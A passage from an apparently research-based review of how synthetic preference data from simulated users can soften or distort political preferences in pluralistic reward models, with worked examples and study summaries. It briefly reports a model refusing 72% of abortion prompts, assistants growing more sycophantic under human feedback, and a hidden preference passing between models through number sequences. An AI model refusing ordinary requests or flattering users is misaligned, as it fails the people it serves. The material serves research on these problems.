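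A reward model with separate group scores would be almost unaffected. Conservatives would still choose the right-coded answer 80% of the time, so the model would learn the correct gap of 1.39. It would have fewer conservative comparisons to learn from, so the estimate would be about 7% less precise.

Refusals are more harmful when they depend on the choice. If all 13.5 refusals per 100 conservative comparisons remove right-coded choices, 66.5 right-coded and 20 left-coded choices remain. The right-coded rate falls from 80% to 76.9%, and the gap shrinks by 13%, from 1.39 to 1.20. Flipping the same 13.5 choices would lower the rate to 66.5% and remove about half of the gap. The generator would have to refuse half of all conservative comparisons, all of them right-coded, to do as much damage as the softening in the main example.

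Softening can therefore matter more than refusal, depending on the refusal rate. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of abortion prompts. If a generator refused conservative comparisons at that rate, and all 72 refused out of every 100 were right-coded, 8 right-coded choices and 20 left-coded ones would remain, and the conservatives in the data would look like liberals.

Real refusals cluster by topic rather than occurring at random. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues checked whether this distorted their results by comparing liberals and conservatives only on combinations of question and profile that a model had answered for both. For Llama 4 Scout, the average difference between its answers to the two groups barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.08 points, so losing different questions for different groups had little effect on that average. The check cannot establish what the refused answers would have been,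 and whether the refusals are harmful depends on those answers.

### Answers that nobody wrote

Labels can accurately record which answer people prefer and still fail to record a group's views. Suppose both answers favour more immigration, one slightly and the other greatly. A voter who wants immigration kept at its present level and a voter who wants it almost stopped will both choose the slight increase, so no reward model can tell them apart from this pair. A model might predict from the pattern of labels that one of them would like a large cut, but no label would confirm or correct that prediction.

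Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how narrow models' answers are. They wrote 60 everyday requests, for things like travel tips or help with writing, and prepared answers that reflected different values. They had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose among the answers, and had 21 models respond freely to the same requests. They then scored the people's choices and the models' responses on two scales from research on global values, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

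People's choices were spread widely over both scales, while the models' English answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends and matched only 41% of human preferences. On average, four answers sampled from the same model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. So someone who wants a reply about a bereavement to mention their faith usually has no such reply to choose.

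The team then tested what assistants could learn from such answers. They took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o always choose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. When the candidates were ordinary model answers, assistants fine-tuned on these choices did little better than chance against their versions from before the fine-tuning. PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, gave the same result. But when the team asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", win rates rose to roughly 70–90%.

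The labelling rule was the same throughout, so the difference in results came from the candidate answers. GPT-4o also judged the final results, which may have inflated the win rates, but that would not explain why only one kind of candidate produced them. The experiment did not train a pluralistic reward model, but the same shortage would affect one, because a separate score for traditional users does not help if they never see a traditional answer.

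Making a model's word choices more random doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found no steady relationship between sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, and the range of values in a model's answers. Similarly, Singh and colleagues found on their non-political questions that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 only reduced the average similarity of a model's answers from 0.96 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Their method of writing from several listed viewpoints reduced it to 0.78, and using several models as well reduced it to 0.71. Less similar answers don't necessarily cover a broader range of political views, but they give users more differences to choose between.

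### How a weakened group can merge with its neighbours

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes each user as a mixture of a few prototypes, much as Shenfeld and colleagues build each user from a few base scores. The prototypes are typical sets of preferences that the system learns from all users' choices. Each user has a non-negative weight on every prototype, and the weights add up to 1. For a new user, the system keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights.

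This design limits how far a new user's predicted preferences can differ from those in the training data. In the version of PAL where a user's ideal answer depends on the prompt, each user's score gap is a weighted average of the prototypes' gaps. Suppose PAL learned two prototypes from the softened data in the main example, with a gap of 0.41 for the conservative prototype and −1.15 for the liberal one, where positive gaps favour the right-coded answer. If a real conservative with a gap of 1.39 then starts using the assistant, the model will never predict that this person chooses the right-coded answer more than 60% of the time, however many comparisons they provide, because no weighted average of the two prototypes can exceed 0.41. A method that allowed weights above 1 could scale the conservative prototype back up to its real strength, as long as softening had changed only the strength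 of its preferences and not their content.

Softening can also make two groups too similar for the system to separate. The example could include a third group, moderates who choose each answer half the time. Distinguishing one conservative from a moderate by two standard errors would take about 11 relevant comparisons if the conservative's rate is 80%, but about 100 if it is 60%. The median PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons across all topics. Mixture models pool evidence from many people, so they may need fewer comparisons per person, but they would still need far more data to identify softened conservatives.

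If the system assigns softened conservatives and an equal number of moderates to one prototype, the combined group chooses the right-coded answer 55% of the time. The gap falls to 0.20, which is half of what it was after softening alone and 86% below the conservatives' original gap.

Chen and colleagues tested how well PAL separates groups. On simulated users with distinct interests, such as art or mathematics, accuracy approached 100% when PAL had as many prototypes as there were real groups and enough comparisons from each user. In another simulation, using several prototypes reduced accuracy when each user had made too few comparisons. On real people's preferences between summaries, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to labellers had removed most of the disagreement from such datasets. PAL can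 therefore recover clear differences between groups, but it gains almost nothing when data collection has removed them.

A related method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), can fail to distinguish between groups of users at all. It compresses each user's choices into a short numerical code, which the reward model uses to adjust its scores. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested VPL on four types of simulated user, who valued helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. The codes stopped varying between users, and the model did not use them. VPL predicted 57.03% of choices correctly, while an ordinary reward model with one score for everybody predicted 57.07%. On a much simpler dataset, where two types of user disagreed about cats and dogs, the same VPL model was 99.67% accurate.

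Kim and Kim suggest two reasons. Noisy, ambiguous choices make the codes unstable, and the reward model can already predict many choices from the answers alone. Softening would contribute to both, because it makes conservatives' choices less consistent and more like everyone else's. The point about softening is an inference, since the experiment did not involve politics or softened data.

Their remedy is to pair each user with an imaginary opposite who reverses every choice, then train the system to assign the two opposite codes. Together with other changes to the model, this raised accuracy on the four user types to 61.56%. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, borrows the technique for the same reason. The technique helps a system keep the differences in its data, but it can't identify which choices a generator has flipped.

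A reward model does not have to merge different groups' scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) that, except in rare special cases, the choices of a population made up of two Bradley–Terry groups are enough to determine both groups' scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states this result for at least five items, with every pair compared. But with synthetic data, separating the groups would recover the scores of the softened conservatives, because they made the choices.

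Setting up more groups in advance has its own drawbacks. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that very small groups may have too little data, and large ones can hide differences among their members. For example, a single "conservative" score could suit free-market conservatives but misrepresent religious traditionalists.

### Users who cannot disagree with ten reward models

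The simulated users in *PersonalLLM*, which are mixtures of ten reward models, have a similar limit. Each user scores an answer as follows:

user's score = w₁ × (score from model 1) + … + w₁₀ × (score from model 10)

The weights are random, but they are never negative and always add up to 1. If all ten models score one answer above another, every possible user does too. For example, if the ten models favour a left-coded answer by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, every user will favour it by an amount in that range. None of the 10,000 users drawn for the experiments could have disagreed. A political judgement that all ten reward models share would therefore look like one that everyone shares.

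Eight chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, wrote all of the candidate answers, which narrows the choice further. A user who would prefer an answer that none of these models produces has no way to show it.

Within these limits, the mixtures produce more disagreement than role-play does. A majority of the simulated users preferred the same answer, out of eight, for only about half of the prompts. When the researchers instead gave a reward model descriptions of 500 personas to role-play, a majority preferred the same answer for nearly 90% of the prompts.

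The researchers also compared their simulated population with real survey answers from OpinionQA. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.817 for conservatives and 0.833 for liberals. The difference is small, but each score compares the whole simulated population with one real group, so the scores do not establish that any individual simulated user resembles a conservative. The researchers offer the simulated users as a difficult practice environment for personalisation methods, and do not claim that these users closely depict human behaviour.

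### Tests that share the error

Developers usually set aside part of a dataset and check how well the reward model predicts its preference labels. If the same generator produced both parts, the test labels contain the same flips as the training labels. A reward model that has learned the softened preferences will then score higher on this test than an accurate one.

In the main example, one reward model predicts that conservatives choose the right-coded answer 60% of the time, as they do in the synthetic data, and another predicts 80%, the real rate. The table gives each model's log loss, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to what actually happened, so lower values are better.

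| Illustrative reward model | Loss on synthetic test labels | Loss on real conservatives' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 60% | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Predicts 80% | 0.78 | 0.50 |

A team that chose between these models using synthetic labels would pick the wrong one. It would also reject any change that made the model match real conservatives' preferences more closely, because the change would raise the test loss.

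Using a different model as the judge may not prevent bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language-model judges favour models trained on data from a related generator. A judge and generator are related if they are the same model, if one inherits from the other, or if they belong to the same family. A developer who generates data with one GPT model and uses another as the judge therefore does not have an independent test.

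Simulated preferences can match real people's closely on average and still be wrong about individuals. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, using the profile that person had written for PRISM, and rank the same four models the participant had ranked. Two were versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on PRISM, one on everyone's pooled feedback and the other with an added component for each individual. The other two were the ordinary Llama model and a version given a description of the user in its prompt. Across all participants, the strength of preference for each model correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 between the real and simulated rankings.

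The individual rankings were much less accurate. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time after reading that person's conversations, and 32% after conducting its own conversations. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. After reading the participants' conversations, GPT-4o also reversed the order of the top two models, the pooled one and the individually trained one, so its rankings led to the wrong conclusion about whether individual training had helped.

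*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) simulated individual evaluators using examples of their own judgements, and compared its predictions with a stricter baseline than guessing, which was to always predict each evaluator's most common label. Its predictions were not significantly better than this baseline. Neither this study nor that of Kirk and colleagues compared accuracy for liberals and conservatives, but both suggest that a reward model's average score on simulated users is weak evidence of how well it serves particular people.

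### When real feedback would correct the error

Personalised systems usually keep learning from their users, so a skew from the synthetic data need not be permanent. Suppose a system starts by treating a new user as a typical softened conservative, who chooses right-coded answers over left-coded ones 60% of the time. It is as confident in that estimate as if it had already seen the user make 20 choices. The user then makes 20 real choices, 16 of them right-coded, and the estimate rises to 70%. After 100 real choices at the same rate, it reaches 77%, close to the user's real rate of 80%.

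These choices have to be about politics, because a user who answers 20 questions about recipes and travel reveals almost nothing about their views on immigration unless the system has learned from other people how the subjects are connected. If it learned those connections from synthetic users, they may be stereotypes. Singh and colleagues also point out that N choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, so eight choices can distinguish at most 256 kinds across every subject the assistant might discuss.

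The answers users choose between must also differ in the relevant way. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) estimates a user's weights on several reward models from pairwise choices. If two answers differ only in tone, the user's choice gives no direct information about how much weight they would give to a political difference, and more comparisons of the same kind do not help. Without any feedback, the method weights every reward model equally, so its default is an average user.

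The system also needs to be flexible enough to represent the preferences it learns. In the PAL example, a real conservative could supply hundreds of clear political choices, and the model would still represent that person as no more conservative than the softened prototype. Retraining the prototypes on real choices would remove that limit, but fitting a new user's weights would not.

The human study by Singh and colleagues gives some evidence that real people's choices can make up for imperfect synthetic training. Participants first chose between pairs of answers, and a model trained only on simulated users then adapted to those choices. It outperformed the unpersonalised model, and it beat a model trained on the varied viewpoints in the same data 72% of the time. But the study left out value-based topics, so the generator was unlikely to soften anyone's preferences.

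The PRISM-X results are less encouraging for individual feedback. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the model trained on pooled human feedback 4.3 points above the ordinary one, and the individually trained model 5.8 points above it. Most of the benefit came from the feedback of a varied group of real people, and individual training added only about 1.5 points. The advantage was no larger in conversations about controversial subjects. One possible reason is that PRISM's answers were too similar to reveal how participants differed, as the experiment by Zhang, Milli and colleagues would suggest.

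Real feedback can also make a model's responses blander. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' responses for several traits, and the two models trained on human preferences committed to clear positions slightly less often than the others. They were also more sycophantic, and participants gave higher ratings to sycophantic responses. A conservative's own feedback could therefore teach an assistant to agree with them more readily without teaching it to make a strong conservative argument.

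## Do reward models lean politically, and does the lean come from the generator?

Some reward models lean left on some topics and by some measures, but no experiment has traced a lean to simulated users. A reward model could also get its lean from its base model, from the people who labelled its data, or from the answers they had to choose between. The source matters because replacing the generator will not remove a lean that came from the base model.

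### Scores for matched statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. They then scored every statement with three open reward models.

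All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap increased with model size, but the models also differed in their training data, so size may not be the cause.

The lean varies widely by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated an overall lean and an adjustment for each topic, and adding the two gives the score gap on that topic. The table shows these gaps for the three open models and for a second group of models, which the researchers trained only on facts. The two groups score on different scales, so the columns can be compared only by the direction of the gaps and the order of the topics.

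| Topic | Gap in three open reward models | Gap in models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 to the left | 0.07 to the left |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 to the left | 0.11 to the left |
| Labour unions | 0.67 to the left | 0.23 to the left |
| Death penalty | 0.48 to the left | 0.15 to the right |
| Immigration | 0.35 to the left | 0.10 to the left |
| Taxation | 0.13 to the right | 0.03 to the right |

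On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 1.37 means choosing the left-leaning statement about 80% of the time, and a gap of 0.35 about 59% of the time. The figures for the open models are rough. Of these six topics, only climate change, renewable energy and taxation differ reliably from the overall lean.

One weakness of this test is that a chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the statements. If its right-leaning statements were blander or clumsier, the reward models may have scored them lower because of the writing rather than the politics. Fulay and colleagues checked the statements for relevance and quality, but they warn about relying on generated text. The test also included no users or personas, so it measures a default lean.

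Simulated partisans are an unlikely source of this lean. Fulay and colleagues say the three models were trained on standard human preference data, although one, UltraRM, was also trained on GPT-4's ratings.

### A lean without anyone's preferences

Fulay and colleagues trained the second group of models to score true statements above false ones, in an attempt to remove the influence of human taste. They started with Pythia base models of three sizes and used four datasets: claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, questions that tend to draw false answers from language models, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and they removed that part before training.

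In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, the trained model still scored left-leaning statements higher. One possible reason is that right-leaning and false statements share some wording, such as "not". To check, the researchers trained a simple model that only counts short word sequences. It showed a similar lean on the GPT-4 and Gemini facts but no consistent pattern on the other three collections, so wording explains little of the result.

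Another possibility is that some left-leaning statements are closer to the scientific consensus, so a model that rewards truth will favour them. That could explain the lean on climate change, but not on labour unions, which have the largest gap in the right-hand column of the table even though most disputes about unions are not about facts. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. Whatever the cause, a developer could delete every political pair from a dataset and still get a reward model with a political lean.

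### Scores compared with survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used a different method and found a less clear pattern. Elle had seven open reward models score every possible answer to each OpinionQA question, then converted the scores into percentages, treating higher-scoring answers as more common opinions. Elle measured how far these percentages were from the real answers of 60 groups of Americans, and ran a second comparison using PRISM participants.

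Overall match with people depended mainly on the reward model, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 for all PRISM participants together, where 1 is perfect. The ranking of groups by match was much more stable across models. If one reward model matched a group relatively well, the others usually did too, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 across political parties.

The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education, which is hard to describe as a left lean. Groups with more extreme ideologies and some religious groups ranked lower. UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model appear in both studies, and they favoured left-leaning statements in one test but showed no simple left lean in the other.

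The conversion to percentages may explain part of this. If a model's scores for the possible answers barely differ, the conversion gives an almost even split, which looks most like the answers of whichever group is most divided. The same problem arose with simulated Republicans when Grief-Albert and colleagues compared base and post-trained models. Even so, if a pluralistic reward model matches ideologically committed people poorly, that is a problem whether or not it favours one side.

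Elle also tested whether simply describing the user's group in the prompt would make a reward model pluralistic. Three kinds of description had almost no effect, and most models matched a group better without a description. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently.

### Chat models as judges

Many pipelines use a chat model to choose between answers, so its political judgement directly affects the labels. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, checked three such judges before using them to score role-played political dilemmas. The judges scored one clearly left-leaning answer, one clearly right-leaning answer and one balanced answer on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Their average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5, respectively.

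The scale measures an answer's political position, not its quality, so a score of −62.3 means only that the judges recognised the answer as strongly right-wing. Khetan and Khetan therefore go too far when they write that the judges penalise right-leaning answers. The score of +15.5 is more interesting because it puts a balanced answer left of centre.

The scoring scheme may also explain that. It combines ten traits, five for each side, and appears to count nuanced pragmatism as left-leaning and moral certainty as right-leaning. Balanced answers are almost always nuanced, so they may score as left-leaning. If the true midpoint is +15.5, seven of the eight models that Khetan and Khetan tested still lean left, but their average scores drop from 25–39 to 9–23. Grok moves from −8 to −23. The size of the correction is uncertain because it is based on only one answer of each kind.

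A judge with a misplaced political midpoint could turn conservative personas into caricatures rather than make them more moderate. If it classifies balanced answers as left-leaning, it might rate them a poor fit for a conservative persona and choose the most partisan answer instead.

### What a reward model keeps from its base model

Developers normally build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the original model's values remain after this training. They had ten leading open reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the rankings of words that psychologists classify as agency words, such as "freedom" and "success",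 with the rankings of communion words, such as "love" and "family".

Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than reward models built on Google's Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data, and the Gemma version gave its top scores to forms of "Love" while the Llama version gave them to forms of "Freedom". The Llama and Gemma language models already differed in the same way, including the versions that had only been pretrained.

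Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

These values do not correspond to the political left and right. The team also tested words linked to five moral concerns. Conservatives typically give more weight than liberals to authority, loyalty and sanctity, while liberals concentrate on care and fairness. On the positive questions, the Llama models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and the Gemma models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher, so each family favoured some concerns from both sides. The experiment shows that values can pass from a base model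 into a reward model, but not that a party preference does.

Reward models could still inherit a political lean from pretraining, since the pretraining data that Ceron and colleagues examined leans left. This would also explain why the models that Fulay and colleagues trained only on facts leaned left.

If the figure of 100,000 pairs applied to politics, the largest synthetic datasets could override much of the base model's lean in scores shared by all users. Scores for one small group would be harder to correct. PERSONA, for example, has only 200 pairs per persona, so a score based mainly on one persona's choices might keep much of that lean.

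An inherited lean would act as a uniform shift to the left, making conservatives look less partisan than they are and liberals more partisan. Consider a shift of 0.35 points, the size of the immigration gap in the earlier table. If both groups actually choose their own side's answer 80% of the time, a reward model with that shift would predict 74% for conservatives and 85% for liberals.

### What a model picks up from a generator

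Training a model on a generator's text can change traits unrelated to the text. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B respond to 52,000 everyday instructions. They then trained those two models and Llama 2 13B on the responses and compared each model before and after training.

The students' scores on tests of social stereotypes changed, but not consistently toward the teacher's. Llama 2 13B's bias score on disability rose from 7.7% to 13.9% after it learned from a smaller model in the same family. Other students became less biased even though their teacher was more biased. A developer therefore cannot predict a student's biases just by measuring the teacher's.

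Shimabucoro and colleagues had the student models choose the better of two answers, as a reward model does. After learning from another model, students agreed with that model's choices up to 13.2% more often than before. After Mixtral learned from Llama 2 7B, it chose answers from Llama 2 models 4.4 points more often and agreed with human judges 9.9 points less often.

This is the best evidence that a generator's preferences can reach a reward model through data that does not mention them. It is indirect because the student models learned from ordinary responses instead of preference pairs, and nobody measured their political lean. The models are also several generations old.

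A small experiment tested whether the same kind of transfer occurs from human labellers. The experimenters used choices that PRISM participants made in conversations with no assigned topic, excluding those where participants had been asked to discuss values or controversies. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, each on about 600 pairs from one country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico), then compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with public opinion in all four countries.

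On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British copies matched their own country slightly better than the other three (by 0.022 and 0.021). The Chilean and Mexican copies matched theirs slightly worse (by 0.033 and 0.016). None of these differences was statistically reliable. Every copy was closest to American and British opinion, as one would expect if the base model's leanings had persisted after training.

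The null result does not rule out transfer, since 600 pairs is far fewer than the 77,000 that did not erase the difference between Llama and Gemma. Researchers at Anthropic had already shown that hidden transfer between models is possible. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the preference.

### Small slants that grow

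A reward model can also exaggerate a weak pattern in its data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined four reward models trained on the same public dataset. The researchers rewrote answers to strengthen one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, people also judged 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature.

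On average across the five features, people slightly disliked a stronger presence of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models clearly favoured it (+0.36). For jargon, a small skew in the training data was enough to produce this kind of gap. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, the labellers had chosen it 54.4% of the time, yet on the rewritten pairs the reward models disagreed with the human majority about jargon more often than they agreed.

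A slight political slant in synthetic labels might grow in the same way, although Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only style. Their most relevant finding is that reward models chose vague answers much more often than people did. Softened opinions are usually vaguer, so if this holds for politics, a reward model could score hedged answers above plain ones for users on both sides, adding to any softening in the labels. But the vagueness test used scientific questions, where people have good reason to want specific answers, so the gap between people and models may be smaller on political questions.

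### Real users and their simulated counterparts

PRISM-X allows a direct comparison between a generator's simulated users and the people they represent. Kirk and colleagues recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in PRISM about two years earlier. They asked each participant to hold four rounds of conversation with the four models: one on any subject, one on a topic connected with their values, one on something controversial in their community and one on their emotional wellbeing.

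GPT-4o played each participant using the person's demographic details, description of their values and instructions for how an AI should behave. The team collected about 8,500 simulated conversations and 25,000 simulated judgements.

As the section on pluralistic reward models described, the simulation got the average ranking nearly right but predicted individual favourites poorly. It also predicted individuals' complete rankings poorly. Judging by the published correlations, GPT-4o put two models in the same order as the participant about 61% of the time after reading that person's conversations, and 56% after holding its own conversations. Guessing would give 50%, and the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed about 79% of the time.

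The political differences in the comparison are mainly in what the simulated users talked about. When Kirk and colleagues grouped the conversations by topic, abortion, Israel–Palestine and British immigration appeared only in groups made up of human conversations. GPT-4o tended to raise familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Kirk and colleagues attribute the missing subjects to safety-tuned models avoiding sensitive topics.

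That explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no base model for comparison. GPT-4o may have produced the most typical example of a controversial subject, and a base model might do the same. The omission also doesn't obviously hurt one side more, since people on both sides care about abortion and immigration. It would still leave a gap in synthetic preference data. A reward model trained without comparisons about abortion has to score answers about it using what it learned from other subjects and what it kept from its base model.

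In a further condition, GPT-4o began with the participant's actual first message and still identified that person's favourite model only about 32% of the time, so the choice of subject does not explain the poor individual judgements.

A language model rated the users' messages for flattery and excessive agreement on a scale from 1 to 10. Real users averaged 1.2 and simulated users 3.4. The simulated users also repeated details from their profiles far more often and resembled one another much more closely. Such users would skew the results of a pipeline like that of Ma and colleagues, which counts silence as approval.

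The assistants' replies to simulated users were also 1.25 points more opinionated, on a similar ten-point scale, than their replies to real people. Synthetic conversations can therefore misrepresent both the answers users receive and how users react to them.

After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as the best 45% of the time and the one listed last 7% of the time. Real participants chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so GPT-4o's bias towards the first position did not favour any particular model. In a pipeline that always listed the left-coded answer first, the same bias would create a left lean with no political cause.

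Kirk and colleagues report the simulation's accuracy by type of conversation, but not by the participants' politics or culture. When GPT-4o read the participants' conversations, its accuracy was about the same for all four types. When it held its own conversations, it was more accurate on values and wellbeing than on freely chosen subjects, and its accuracy did not reliably differ between controversial and freely chosen subjects.

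PRISM did not record political affiliation, so a political breakdown would need new information. It did record religion, and the 530 participants include 190 Christians and 270 non-religious people, enough for a rough comparison using the human and simulated data that the team has released. The eight Muslim participants are too few to support any conclusion. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Kirk and colleagues point out that newer simulation methods are considerably more advanced than the simple profile prompts they used.

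### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have trained pluralistic reward models on simulated partisans and scored them against real partisans. Some studies compare simulated partisans with real ones but don't train models on the results, and others train reward models on simulated users but don't cover politics.

A suitable experiment could begin with 500 conservatives and 500 liberals, including people with unpopular views. Each would compare 20 pairs of answers on subjects such as abortion, immigration and policing. All the pairs would come from one pool, and human writers would supply some of the answers so that both sides had strong positions to choose from. A generator would then simulate each participant, using a profile based on that person's survey responses, and choose between the same pairs. Any difference between the human and simulated labels would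 then have to come from the chooser, not the answers.

The researchers would train otherwise identical pluralistic reward models on four sets of labels:

- the participants' own choices;
- the choices of a safety-tuned chat model playing the participants;
- the choices of that chat model's base version playing them;
- the participants' own choices, with enough flipped at random to match the chat model's overall error rate.

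The random flips separate ordinary noise from political error. The researchers would repeat the training on a second base model, because Christian and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of base model could change the outcome. They would then test every reward model on the choices of another 500 conservatives and 500 liberals, and publish the error and its direction for each side. The table shows which source each result would point to.

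| Result on real people's choices | Likely source of the lean |
|---|---|
| The reward model trained on human choices leans as much as the others | The reward model's base model, or the answers on offer |
| The lean changes when the researchers switch the reward model's base model | The reward model's base model |
| The chat model's labels weaken one side's preferences more, but random flips do not | The generator |
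| The chat model's labels have this effect, but its base version's labels do not | The generator's post-training |

The experiment would be large enough to detect a serious distortion. Suppose 80% of a side's choices favour its own answers, and any two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. With 500 test participants on that side, the experiment would estimate the 80% to within about 1.3 percentage points and the real score gap to within about 0.08. That margin is much smaller than the drop of almost a full point that softening caused in the conservatives' gap in the earlier worked example. At the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues report, the 40,000 human comparisons would cost about $52,000.

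An easier first step would be to ask the PRISM-X participants about their politics and split the existing human and simulated rankings by their answers. That would test whether GPT-4o simulates one side's rankings less accurately, but not what a reward model would learn from those errors.

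## What can builders of synthetic preference data do about it?

Builders can repair some of the damage at every stage of the pipeline. Weighting the data restores much of what the model's refusals remove. Opinions the model has softened are harder to restore, because builders first need data from real people to know what those people would have said.

### Starting from real people's answers

A generator that receives someone's actual survey answers has less of that person's politics to invent. PLURAL works this way, and Agarwal and colleagues tested how much the survey answers help. They produced two versions of preference data for India, using the same generators and writing steps. One version started from about 1,300 model-written PersonaHub descriptions that mention India, and the other from answers that Indians gave in the Integrated Values Survey. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on each version,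 had it give advice on everyday dilemmas, and compared the advice with India's scores on nine cultural dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy, from a separate study of managers.

| Training data | Average error on a 1–7 scale | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| PersonaHub, about 5,000 rows | 1.213 | 7% |
| PLURAL, about 5,000 rows | 1.069 | 18% |
| PLURAL, all 18,096 Indian rows | 0.943 | 28% |

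At equal size, the survey-based data cut the error by more than twice as much as the persona-based data. Some of that advantage may come from subject matter, because the survey's questions steer every scenario toward values, while a persona can lead to any topic. The target was a national average, so the result doesn't show whether India's religious traditionalists or its secular minority gained more.

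This repair is easy wherever a good survey exists, but it covers only the questions in the survey. It also doesn't correct softened opinions. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 triplets by hand and found that 98% matched the direction of the respondent's answers, but a softened opinion would pass that check because its direction stays the same. Training then removed much of the variety preserved in the data. The models trained for five different countries differed from one another only 18% as much as the countries themselves do. Training on the preferred answers alone, without the rejected ones, raised this to between 23% and 30%.

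Builders without a suitable survey may have other records of behaviour. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from people's shopping histories, film reviews or answers to unrelated surveys. The model then used these personas to predict how groups such as Democrats or people over 65 would answer five target surveys. On four of the five, personas based on shopping histories were less accurate than a prompt that gave only one fact, such as "You are Male".

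The main problem was that the model had to guess each shopper's age, party and other traits, and it often guessed wrong. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers supplied the true traits. It improved most reliably when they built the personas from other answers to the target survey, with especially large gains for small groups. A builder who has only purchase records should therefore ask consenting customers about their politics instead of having a model guess.

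Even when a model is given a correct profile of a person, it can answer as a stereotype. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as it does among real Americans. The usual remedies are a higher sampling temperature, an instruction to avoid stereotypes or a longer backstory, but these mostly made each simulated person erratic. When Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B answered twice as the same person, 15% to 18% of its answers switched sides, compared with 8% for real people who were asked again ten days later. In preference data, such switching would act as labelling noise and shrink every score gap.

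The proposed alternative gives each persona a fixed level of interest in politics, a separate importance rating for each of six basic values, and stated departures from the party line. A Republican persona might be noticeably more liberal than her party on health care but agree with it on taxes. Personas with less interest in politics depart from the party line more often, as real voters do. A final step adjusts the answers until each party's totals match published survey tables.

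With this method, Qwen's simulated people switched sides 7% of the time. At equal levels of consistency, their opinions on different issues also fitted together more realistically than with any of the six alternatives. The method did less well with GPT-6.1 Sol, where a simpler method was more accurate once both used the party tables. The final step can undo softening in multiple-choice answers, for example by changing some 4s to 5s when the simulated answers include fewer 5s than the survey. This step needs a published table for each question, and it cannot change the text that a model writes for the persona.

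### Changing the generator or the question

Base models generally predict people's responses better than post-trained models do, so a builder could have a base model play the user and a chat model write the candidate answers. The builder would need a base model with downloadable weights and would have to filter out some incoherent text. This approach would reduce refusals and repetition but may not remove the asymmetry, since the base-model interviews by Kang and colleagues still matched Democrats better than Republicans.

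Rewording the question takes almost no effort. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models answer ten American election-survey questions as 5,441 simulated respondents. On average, all three models chose the socially approved answer too often. Nine of the questions had such an answer, and it was always the more left-leaning one.

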